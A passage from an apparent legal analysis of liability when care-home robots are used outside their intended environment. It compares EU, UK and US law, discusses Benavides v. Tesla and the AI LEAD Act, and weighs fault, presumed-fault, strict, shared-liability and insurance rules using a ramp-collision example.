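| Delivery robot whose safety functions depend on machine learning | Probably high-risk machinery, with its requirements in separate machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
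| Fall monitor | High-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess; otherwise usually not | 2 August 2028 |
| Lift that only follows button presses | Probably not an AI system | None |

Under the amended Article 6, software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, so a manufacturer can't avoid the high-risk category just by calling its software a convenience. But a robot with a wireless connection isn't high-risk merely because its radio needs an independent assessment.

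The rules for machinery matter most for the ramp example, because a delivery robot that isn't a medical device is normally machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where most duties don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and also requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

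The Commission's list of AI Act provisions to carry over includes the design requirements for human oversight but not Article 26, which requires deployers to assign trained people to that oversight. Manufacturers will therefore have to build delivery robots that somebody can oversee, but the AI Act won't require the home to assign a trained person to do it. Any such duty would have to come from workplace or care law.

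Article 26 is more secure for exoskeletons and other medical devices. The Commission may relax some AI Act requirements where medical-device law already protects people equally well, but it may not do so for any article after Article 25.

The Omnibus also weakened the general training duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They now have to take measures to support its development but don't have to guarantee any particular level, so ten minutes of instruction might be enough. The duty also covers other people who operate the system on the deployer's behalf, which would include an agency worker.

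Read literally, the new wording applies Article 4 to a home with a low-risk delivery robot but not to one whose robot is high-risk machinery, because Article 4 is missing from the short list of provisions that cover such machinery. A court might avoid that odd reading, and the home would still have its duties as an employer either way.

Older designs may be exempt from the high-risk rules for years. If the first unit of a model reached the EU market before the deadline, the manufacturer can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. An exoskeleton built and leased to a clinic in 2030 could be exempt because the manufacturer sold the first unit of that model in 2027.

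Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). Member states decide how far regulators can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might pay much less than a private one for the same failure. The AI Act doesn't give the injured patient a right to compensation in either case.

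### The new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, compensation from a manufacturer comes mainly through product liability law. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Robots placed on the market by that date stay under the 1985 rules, so two identical robots could fall under different law.

Member states have until the same date to pass the directive into national law, and a resident's lawyer will need to check the national version. National versions may differ, for example, on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

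Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users, who in a care home include people who are frail or have dementia. It must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so, which counts against the maker of a fall monitor that misses a fall.

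In the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse resulting from a machine user's lack of concentration. According to the recitals, a warning also can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The manual's sentence about ramps therefore helps the manufacturer, but it may not be a complete defence if a cheap tilt sensor would have stopped the robot at the top of the ramp.

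The resident has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is difficult when the manufacturer holds the test results and the robot's log. Under the directive, if the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. In technically complex cases, the resident may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

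If a defect and the home's carelessness together caused the injury, a liable manufacturer still owes the resident full compensation, but it can then try to recover part of it from the home. Only the fault of the injured person, or of somebody for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the award.

A home becomes a manufacturer under the directive if it substantially modifies a robot outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Fitting larger wheels so that the robot can climb ramps could count as a substantial modification, because it changes what the robot can do and creates a risk that the maker never assessed. Muting a warning through the ordinary settings menu probably wouldn't count.

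In other cases, a claim against the home depends on national law. A German employer, unlike a French one, can avoid one kind of liability for an employee's act by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, although the resident can also bring a claim under their contract with the home.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made these claims easier by giving people better access to evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, a presumption that a deployer's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a resident in the EU will have stronger tools for getting evidence from the manufacturer than from the home, even when the home made most of the mistakes.

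### The United Kingdom

An English court would probably start with the home's negligence. The home owed the resident a duty of care and breached it by muting the warnings and leaving an untrained person in charge. The court could also make the home pay for the agency worker's own carelessness under vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their workers' wrongs. Because the worker came from an agency, the court would have to decide whether the agency, the home or both controlled the work closely enough to be liable.

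The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to choose equipment that suits the working conditions, to use it only where it is suitable, and to train both its users and their supervisors. A home that runs a level-floor robot on a ramp with an untrained worker has probably broken all of these rules. For accidents since October 2013, a breach no longer gives anyone an automatic right to damages, but a court can still rely on it when deciding whether the home was negligent. Regulators can prosecute separately.

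The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has tried to work out how English law applies to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The group published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, and very few AI cases have reached the courts. But Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, says courts have widely cited the group's earlier statements on digital assets, so judges may well pay attention to this one.

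The UKJT's view is that nobody can be vicariously liable for a robot, because a robot isn't a legal person. A hospital may still be liable, even if it wasn't careless itself, when it owes a patient a "non-delegable duty", which it can't discharge by handing the work to somebody else. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises the UKJT's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and can't avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* explains that the trust may have to pay even if it took all reasonable steps, and may then seek a contribution from the developer.

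The same reasoning could apply to a care home. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court gave care-home residents as a likely example of people vulnerable enough to be owed such a duty. But the UKJT's argument depends on diagnosis being integral to the healthcare the trust had promised. A robot that lifts residents or monitors them for falls performs a similarly central task. A robot that fetches linen is a harder case, though the home in the ramp example was careless anyway, so the resident wouldn't need this argument.

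Missing records can count against the party that should have kept them. Mandagere describes a principle under which a court judges the claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. If a home should have logged who muted the traction warnings but didn't, the court might be more willing to believe the resident's account. Experts can also fill gaps by experiment, such as by measuring the robot's stopping distance on the ramp.

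English courts sometimes relax the but-for test when several parties have contributed to one injury. In the previous chapter's example of a muted alert and a flat phone battery, correcting either one alone would not have brought help, so neither failure passes that test. On Mandagere's account, a party can be liable for a "material contribution" if the harm would not have happened without the combined failures. *AI and liability* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) describes a narrower rule, which applies only when no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. The muted alert was sufficient to leave the resident without help, so the case might succeed on Mandagere's account and fail under the narrower rule. The ramp accident avoids this difficulty if each failure passes the but-for test.

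The resident can also sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. The Act is probably relevant to AI only when the software is part of a physical product, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, and a care robot clearly qualifies. In deciding whether a product is defective, the court considers both its warnings and what people might reasonably be expected to do with it. The Act lacks the EU's new presumptions, so the resident would find it harder to prove a defect than in an EU country.

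Pinsent Masons highlights the UKJT's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. This does little to help the resident here, because a person chose the ramp. The manufacturer would be in a much weaker position if the robot had planned the route itself.

### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, so who is liable can vary by state. Courts generally recognise claims for defective design and for inadequate warnings, and many expect manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse. A Michigan statute, for example, protects a manufacturer from liability for misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

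States disagree about how far a warning protects a seller from liability. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of the law, lets sellers assume that people will read and follow their warnings. The 1998 *Restatement (Third)* instead requires a safer design where one is reasonable and a warning would leave a significant risk. A court following the older approach might accept "level floors only" as a complete defense, while one following the newer approach would ask why the robot had no tilt sensor.

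A resident who claims the warning was inadequate would probably argue that it should have been on the robot, where a night worker could see it, not just in the manual. The resident would also have to show that a better warning would have made a difference. That may be difficult if the staff had been using the ramp for weeks and knew what the manual said.

The home would face an ordinary negligence claim. Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, including the injured person if they were careless. In some states each defendant owes only its own percentage, while in others the claimant can sometimes collect the whole sum from one defendant.

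### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how an American jury can divide responsibility when somebody uses a machine outside its intended environment, though the case involved a car and a private driver rather than an assistive robot and an institution. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

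Tesla's manual described the steering function as intended for controlled-access highways, which have no intersections. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using it on roads like this one. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's automatic speed control.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies a total of about $129 million ($42.6 million ÷ 0.33). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

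Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that the recklessness of the driver, McGee, caused the collision, not any defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal is still pending.

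In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce object to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reject the verdict or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

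The comparison with the care home has limits. A jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, and this one may not survive the appeal. The plaintiffs also relied on how Tesla had presented Autopilot to drivers, whereas a care home gets a manual and probably some training from the manufacturer. Still, the jury gave Tesla a third of the blame even though the driver wasn't looking at the road, so a robot maker may still be partly liable when the deployer was careless.

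### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) to create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. The bill is not yet law. The bill tracker PolicySoup's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, listed it as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026.

Under the bill, a developer would be strictly liable for a system that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A deployer would be liable as a developer mainly if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system contrary to its intended use and thereby caused the harm.

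The word "intentionally" would matter a lot in the ramp example. The agency worker meant to send the robot down the ramp but didn't know that the manual ruled it out. A court would have to decide whether choosing the ramp was enough to count as intentional misuse, or whether somebody had to know that it was misuse. If knowledge is necessary, an institution that never trained its staff could fare better than one that trained them well and then broke the rules. The resident could probably still bring a state negligence claim, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

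A court could also hold the deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That would help a resident whose care home had leased a robot from a small foreign company that later went bankrupt. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the federal claim against a deployer that had neither modified nor intentionally misused the system.

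### The care-home accident under the three systems

This analysis assumes the robot is new enough to fall under the EU's new directive and isn't a medical device. The resident was standing still, so each of the home's failures helped cause the collision. The robot also had no tilt sensor, although one would have been cheap and effective.

| Question | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the home liable? | Very probably, under national negligence or contract law | Very probably, for negligence | Very probably, for negligence under state law |
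| Is the manufacturer liable? | Quite possibly, because the misuse was foreseeable | Quite possibly, but the defect is harder to prove | It depends partly on how much weight the state gives to warnings |
| How does the resident get the manufacturer's evidence? | New disclosure rules, with a presumption of defect if it refuses | Ordinary court disclosure | Extensive pre-trial discovery |
| What if the home can't pay? | A liable manufacturer owes the full amount | A liable manufacturer owes the full amount | A liable manufacturer may owe only its own percentage |
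| Could a regulator punish the home? | Probably not under Article 26, but possibly under workplace or care law | Yes, under workplace or care law | Possibly, under state licensing or federal nursing-home rules |

For the resident, the biggest difference between jurisdictions may be who bears the loss if a defendant goes bankrupt. Suppose the injury costs 300,000 in the local currency, and a court puts 70% of the responsibility on the home and 30% on the manufacturer. If the home has no money or insurance, a liable manufacturer in the EU or the UK must still pay the resident the full 300,000. It can try to recover 210,000 from the home, probably without success. In an American state where each defendant owes only its own share, the manufacturer pays the resident only 90,000.

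Responsibility would shift towards the home if the robot had been designed with a working tilt sensor and staff had taped over it. The manufacturer could argue that it had done what anyone could reasonably expect, and the home might then be the only party liable in all three systems. If instead the forward sensor had failed before the trip, the manufacturer would be the more obvious defendant, unless the home had damaged the sensor.

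The agency worker could also be personally liable, but a resident is more likely to pursue an organisation with insurance. The home and the manufacturer may have agreed in the lease how to divide the cost. Such a clause can't take away the resident's product liability claim in the EU or the UK, but it may leave the home paying the manufacturer's share as well as its own. Before agreeing to cover all losses from use outside the manual, a manager should find out how often staff already use the ramp.

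## Choosing a liability rule for use outside the intended environment

Under present law, a resident hit by the robot on the ramp can usually sue both the home and the manufacturer, but the court decides case by case how much the home's departure from the manual matters. Lawmakers could settle more of this in advance. A good rule would compensate the resident, give both companies a reason to prevent the accident, spare the resident from having to prove things that only the defendants know, and keep useful robots in service. These aims conflict, because the rule that compensates residents most reliably may also lead some homes to send the robot back.

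### The candidate rules and who supports them

Under a *fault-only* rule, the resident has to prove that the home was careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) defends this approach for AI systems that act on somebody's behalf, though it accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is unavailable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests companies could be liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an AI agent, as they already are for human agents under American law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a hybrid standard, proposed by Mihailis Diamantis, that compares an AI system's performance with that of both humans and other algorithms. For a delivery robot, a court might ask whether a carer pushing a trolley, or another robot, would have hit the resident.

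A *presumption of fault* reverses the burden of proof, so the home pays unless it shows that it took reasonable care. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) proposed this for most AI systems. An operator could escape liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed updates. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament, Bertolini (2025) considers a similar rule for high-risk systems an acceptable compromise.

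Neither proposal makes the presumption depend on use outside the design envelope. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, came closer in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) by proposing to shift the burden of proof onto a party that broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A presumption against a deployer who used a robot outside its design envelope would extend this idea from safety rules to the manufacturer's limits.

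*Strict liability* makes the home pay for harm even if it was careful. The Expert Group recommends it for operators of technology that may typically cause significant harm outside private settings, and suggests AI-driven delivery and cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed as candidates. If the home chooses the robot's trips and another company continually updates its software, whichever has more control over the risk would be liable. The group doubts that strict liability suits stationary robots in confined places, where few people are at risk and a contract or workers' compensation already protects them. A robot in a care-home corridor falls in between, because it moves but the residents have a contract with the home.

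The Parliament's 2020 draft also made operators of listed high-risk systems strictly liable, except in cases of force majeure (an extraordinary outside event). Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, but the Commission instead proposed the weaker AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. Bertolini still favours strict liability for high-risk systems, preferably with a single operator as the defendant. Strict liability only for use outside the design envelope would be milder than any of these proposals, because they all cover proper use as well as misuse.

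A *full misuse defence* would let the manufacturer pay nothing whenever somebody used the robot outside its stated limits. Tesla comes close to this position in its *Benavides* appeal, where it blames the driver's recklessness rather than the car. At the other extreme, *Law Proofing the Future* cites Matthew Wansley's suggestion of strict liability for every automated-vehicle crash, regardless of operator error.

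*Shared liability* would make the manufacturer pay part of the loss if the misuse was foreseeable and cheap to prevent. *Operational Agency* (2026) supports such a standard, since it treats easily bypassed safeguards as an unreasonable design choice when sturdier ones were feasible. The Expert Group would similarly require producers to design, describe and market products so that operators can meet their own duties. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

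*Compulsory insurance* or a *compensation fund* can accompany any of these rules. The European Parliament (2017) asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some categories of robot, similar to car insurance, with a fund for uninsured harm. In 2020 the Parliament supported compulsory insurance for high-risk systems but rejected a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in cover. It still encouraged temporary national funds for exceptional cases. The Expert Group would use funds to pay victims who are entitled to compensation but can't collect it.

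### The economic theory of accidents

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. A precaution that costs 50,000 and prevents 10,000 of harm makes society poorer, so the law should not aim to prevent every accident. He also proposed placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

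The Expert Group debated who this would be for self-driving cars. The producer seemed the better candidate if malfunctions came to cause most accidents, but owners would still decide when, where and why to use the car. The ramp example raises the same difficulty, because the home chose the ramp and the manufacturer could have stopped the robot from using it.

The economist Steven Shavell compared fault and strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If courts set the standard of care correctly and defendants can pay, both rules give a company reason to take the right precautions, but they differ in how much they discourage the activity itself. Under a fault rule, a care home that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may keep sending the robot on trips that aren't worth the risk. Under strict liability, the home pays for those accidents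 and so has reason to weigh the risk of each trip. But this can also discourage worthwhile trips if residents get most of the benefit.

American courts have a test for carelessness called the Hand formula, from a 1947 case. Omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Courts usually have to guess the probability, but *Operational Agency* points out that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply it. A delivery robot's record of slipping on the ramp might too.

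The theory assumes that companies respond to the threat of liability. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has increased spending on safety, and gives more credit to regulation and companies' concern for their reputation. Shavell himself, with Mitchell Polinsky, argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that liability may add little when regulation and market pressure already protect buyers. They limited the argument to widely sold products, and few assistive robots are widely sold. If liability does little to improve safety, lawmakers should give more weight to compensation and ease of proof.

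### An example: training or a software limit

Suppose a care home's robot has a 4% chance each year of a collision on the ramp, which would cause a loss of 1,000,000. The home can train its staff better, or the manufacturer can add a software limit that keeps the robot away from the ramp. The limit sometimes fails because the robot loses track of its position. The figures are invented.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Remaining risk | Expected loss | Total |
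|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Training | 20,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Software limit | 5,000 | 2% | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Both | 25,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 30,000 |

The software limit alone is cheapest, although it leaves twice as much risk as training does. Adding training to the limit would cost 20,000 and prevent only another 15,000 of expected loss.

If the limit costs C, the total cost is C + 20,000 with the limit alone and 30,000 with training alone. Training alone is therefore cheaper when the limit costs more than 10,000, as it might in a home that often has to remap its building.

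The table also counts only collisions on the ramp, so the example doesn't justify leaving overseers untrained. Training should also help staff handle lifts and missed falls, and if it prevented more than 5,000 a year in other harm, it would be a better choice than the limit alone.

With a full misuse defence, fitting the limit would cost the manufacturer 5,000 and save it nothing in compensation, so it has little reason to do so unless buyers demand it. A home that expected to pay for accidents and knew the true risk would pay 5,000 to avoid 20,000 of expected loss. But a home that believed the risk was below 1% would refuse, because halving that risk would save less than 5,000. Experience is unlikely to correct that belief quickly, because even with a 4% yearly risk, a home has an 82% chance of going five years without an accident (0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82).

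Shared liability gives the manufacturer a direct reason to fit the limit. If the home does no extra training, the limit prevents 20,000 of expected loss, so fitting it saves the manufacturer money if it bears more than 25% of the loss. The *Benavides* jury put Tesla's share at 33%, which would be just enough. If fitting the limit freed the manufacturer from all liability, it would avoid its share of the full 40,000, and a share above 12.5% would be enough.

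These incentives weaken if the manufacturer expects homes to train their staff well. The limit would then prevent only another 5,000 of expected loss, which is no more than the limit costs. A manufacturer that bore only part of the loss would therefore not install it.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Compensation | Prevention | Proof | Useful adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault only | Poor if the resident can't prove carelessness | Encourages care by the home, if claims succeed | Hard, because the home holds the records | Deters homes least |
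| Presumed fault outside the envelope | Better, unless the home proves it was careful | Encourages care and good records | Easier for the resident | A modest burden on well-run homes |
| Strict liability for the deployer outside the envelope | Best, if the home can pay | Strong for the home, indirect for the manufacturer | Easiest, though causation still matters | May end beneficial exceptions |
| Full misuse defence for the manufacturer | Only from the home | Weak for the manufacturer | Invites disputes about what counts as misuse | Robots may cost less, but homes carry more risk |
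| Shared liability for foreseeable misuse | Better, with two possible payers | Encourages both to act | Harder, because experts must assess the design | May raise prices |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | Protects against bankruptcy | Depends on how premiums are set | Depends on the liability rule | Premiums may exclude small homes |

A combination of rules seems best for a mobile robot among people who haven't agreed to the risk. The home would be presumed to be at fault if it used the robot outside a clear design limit, the manufacturer would share liability if it could have prevented the misuse cheaply, and insurance would cover both. The resident would have to show that the robot was outside the limit but would not have to reconstruct the home's training programme. A home with good records could still rebut the presumption.

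The same approach could deal with missing logs. The Expert Group would presume that whatever the logs should have proved is true, unless the defendant shows otherwise. *Acting with AI* likewise argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

The strongest argument against this combination is that it would be expensive to litigate. Bertolini argues that layers of defences create uncertainty, and that the victim should have one obvious defendant who pays first and then recovers money from others. A company that had paid for several similar accidents could combine its claims against the manufacturer. For example, a care group with ten ramp collisions would be better placed to prove a design defect than one resident with a broken hip. But making the care home pay first works only if it has the money, and a small home might hesitate to sue its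 only robot supplier.

A full misuse defence may also distort verdicts because it is all-or-nothing. Some American states deny compensation to claimants who are mostly to blame for their own injuries. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with a 51% cut-off were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim than juries in states with no cut-off. These states may differ in other ways, but jurors might also avoid finding misuse if it would leave a resident with nothing.

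### Vague or defensively narrow instructions

A liability rule based on the manual gives the manufacturer a reason to make the manual very restrictive. The manufacturer could sell a robot to dementia units and then forbid its use near anyone with dementia, or require a trained person within two metres at all times, even though homes buy delivery robots to save that person's time. Every ordinary trip would then be outside the manual's limits, and the home would be presumed liable.

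Vague wording causes a similar problem. A night worker who reads "Use only in suitable conditions" can't tell whether the robot may be used on a ramp, but after an accident there, the manufacturer could say that the conditions were plainly unsuitable.

The presumption should therefore apply only if the limit was specific, the home could realistically follow it, and the manufacturer's marketing was consistent with it. The manufacturer should also have to produce the test or risk assessment behind the limit. If it never tested the robot on slopes, it should have to say so, but banning use on slopes can still be reasonable without that evidence. A court could compare the manual with how most customers use the robot. If the manufacturer's fleet data show that nearly all of them break a rule, the rule probably exists to protect the manufacturer.

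Manufacturers might respond by setting the limits in their manuals too broadly, but they would then have a much weaker defence if a robot injured someone while being used within those limits. That risk should discourage them from doing so.

### Emergencies and beneficial off-label use

Suppose a fire breaks out and the only carer nearby uses a lifting robot to move a resident who is over its weight limit. The robot drops her and she breaks an arm. Under a presumption of fault, the home could avoid liability by showing that leaving her in the room would have been worse. Under strict liability, the home would have to pay for her injury even though the rescue was sensible, unless the fire counted as force majeure, which is doubtful if it started in the home's kitchen.

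An emergency exception should apply only when there is immediate danger, no safer option is available in time, and the home could not reasonably have planned for the event. A home that is short of staff every weekend would not qualify on that basis.

Off-label use is a harder case because it can be deliberate and still benefit the patient. American doctors can legally prescribe many medicines for uses the regulator hasn't approved. If a patient is harmed, a court generally asks whether the doctor met professional standards, and departing from the label doesn't settle that question. The off-label exoskeleton sessions at three French centres had similar protections, including screening and trained staff.

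Strict liability could end such sessions. If these patients suffered fractures at the 3.4% rate estimated earlier for people training with exoskeletons, and each fracture cost 50,000, the clinic would expect to pay 1,700 per patient. It would pay this only for patients outside the approved group, although approved patients can break bones too. A presumption of fault would be fairer, with a defence for clinics that obtained the patient's consent, screened them properly and supervised every session.

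The European Parliament recognised a similar distinction in 2020, in a draft that contrasts systems that endanger unknown people in a public square with surgery on patients who have consented. A resident who happens to be at the bottom of a ramp is more like the people in the square.

### A small care home that cannot pay

A liability rule is much less effective when the defendant has little money, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Suppose the home in the cost example has 200,000 and no insurance. If an accident causes a loss of 1,000,000, the home can pay at most 200,000. The software limit would save it only 4,000 a year in expected payments (2% of 200,000) but cost 5,000. Training would save it 6,000 but cost 20,000. Even under stricter liability, the home would have no financial reason to buy either, and the resident would recover at most a fifth of the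 loss.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that the resident is compensated, but it would encourage prevention only if insurers charged safer homes less. An insurer that knew the risks might charge a home 40,000 a year without the software limit and 20,000 with it, before adding its own costs. If it charged every home the same, the home would again have little financial reason to buy the limit. Insurers could ask for training records and stopping tests, though small homes would find the paperwork hard.

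The insurance industry has objected to a blanket insurance requirement. Nicolas Jeanmart of the trade body Insurance Europe said that compulsory insurance needs certain market conditions, such as enough claims data, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017). The lack of claims data is still a serious problem for assistive robots, because their accident records are sparse. A requirement could start with lifting robots and heavy mobile robots, and insurers could share anonymised claims.

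Capping compensation would make the risk easier to insure. The Parliament's 2020 draft set a cap of €2 million for death or injury, to be divided among the victims if one operation of the system hurt several people. That amount would cover the loss in this example, but Bertolini objects that a single cap can be far too high for a household gadget and far too low for an accident with several victims.

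A fund could pay when a home has no insurance or its insurer fails, but it should then recover what it can from the home. If every home pays the same contribution, careful homes subsidise careless ones. In 2017 the European Parliament listed, as one option, limited liability for companies that pay into a fund. This would further weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, because those companies would be liable for less if an accident happened.

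### Misuse that did not cause the harm

In one version of the ramp accident, a failed forward sensor would have caused the collision on any floor. If a breach of the manual were enough for a full misuse defence, the manufacturer would escape liability for its own faulty sensor. Any misuse defence should therefore apply only if the misuse caused the harm.

The presumption against the home needs a similar limit, so the home should be able to show from the robot's log that the ramp made no difference. If the log is missing because the home failed to keep it, the court could presume causation as well as fault. If the manufacturer never supplied a working recorder, the home should be able to recover what it paid from the manufacturer, as the Expert Group proposes.

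Sometimes nobody can establish what caused an accident. Bertolini imagines a driver with two bionic arms who is killed when his car leaves the road. The driver may have made a mistake or missed a maintenance appointment, an arm may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have maintained it badly. Bertolini argues that making everyone jointly liable doesn't solve the problem, because some of them may have contributed nothing to the accident. He prefers to have one operator pay regardless of the cause.

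The Expert Group would allow joint liability in a narrower situation. If several companies together supply parts of one commercial and technological unit, and the victim can show that one of the parts caused the harm but not which one, all the companies would be liable. This could help a resident whose home leased a robot and its alert system as a package. The rule probably wouldn't cover the agency that supplied the night worker, because the agency didn't supply any of that package.

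### The best case for deployers and manufacturers

Deployers often don't know why a limit exists. A care home with two carers on duty at night doesn't have the knowledge that the manufacturer gains from its tests and from hundreds of other customers. If the law makes every departure from the manual expensive, the home may stop using a lifting robot and have its carers lift residents by hand, which could injure both.

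This is a good argument against strict liability for every departure. It is less persuasive against a presumption of fault, because the home doesn't need the manufacturer's test data to show that it trained its staff, answered the warnings and asked about the ramp. A small home may struggle to keep records of these steps, so the manufacturer should supply a robot that logs most of them automatically.

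Manufacturers can reply that they never see most of the buildings in which their robots work. The home knows where its ramps are, decides who works at night and can stop the robot at once. If manufacturers have to pay for misuse, they will raise prices for everyone. For example, suppose each accident causes a loss of 1,000,000, and nine homes have a 1% yearly accident risk while a tenth has a 4% risk. The average expected loss is 13,000 per home each year. If every home paid that amount to cover the losses, each careful home would pay 3,000 more than its own expected loss, and the careless one would pay 27,000 less.

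Hindsight is another danger for manufacturers, because after an accident somebody can nearly always think of a cheap safeguard that would have prevented it. A robot with a safeguard against every conceivable misuse might stop too often to be usable. Shared liability should therefore depend on what the manufacturer knew or should have known when it sold the robot or last updated it, and on whether the safeguard was practical then. Manufacturers may also worry that juries will blame them simply because they have more money, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Hans that found no support for a simple version of that theory.

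Even if the manufacturer pays only part of each loss, it finds it harder to keep careful homes from subsidizing careless ones. It could charge less to homes that share their training records and keep the location limit switched on. But it would then know which customers had switched the limit off, and a court could ask why it kept leasing robots to them.
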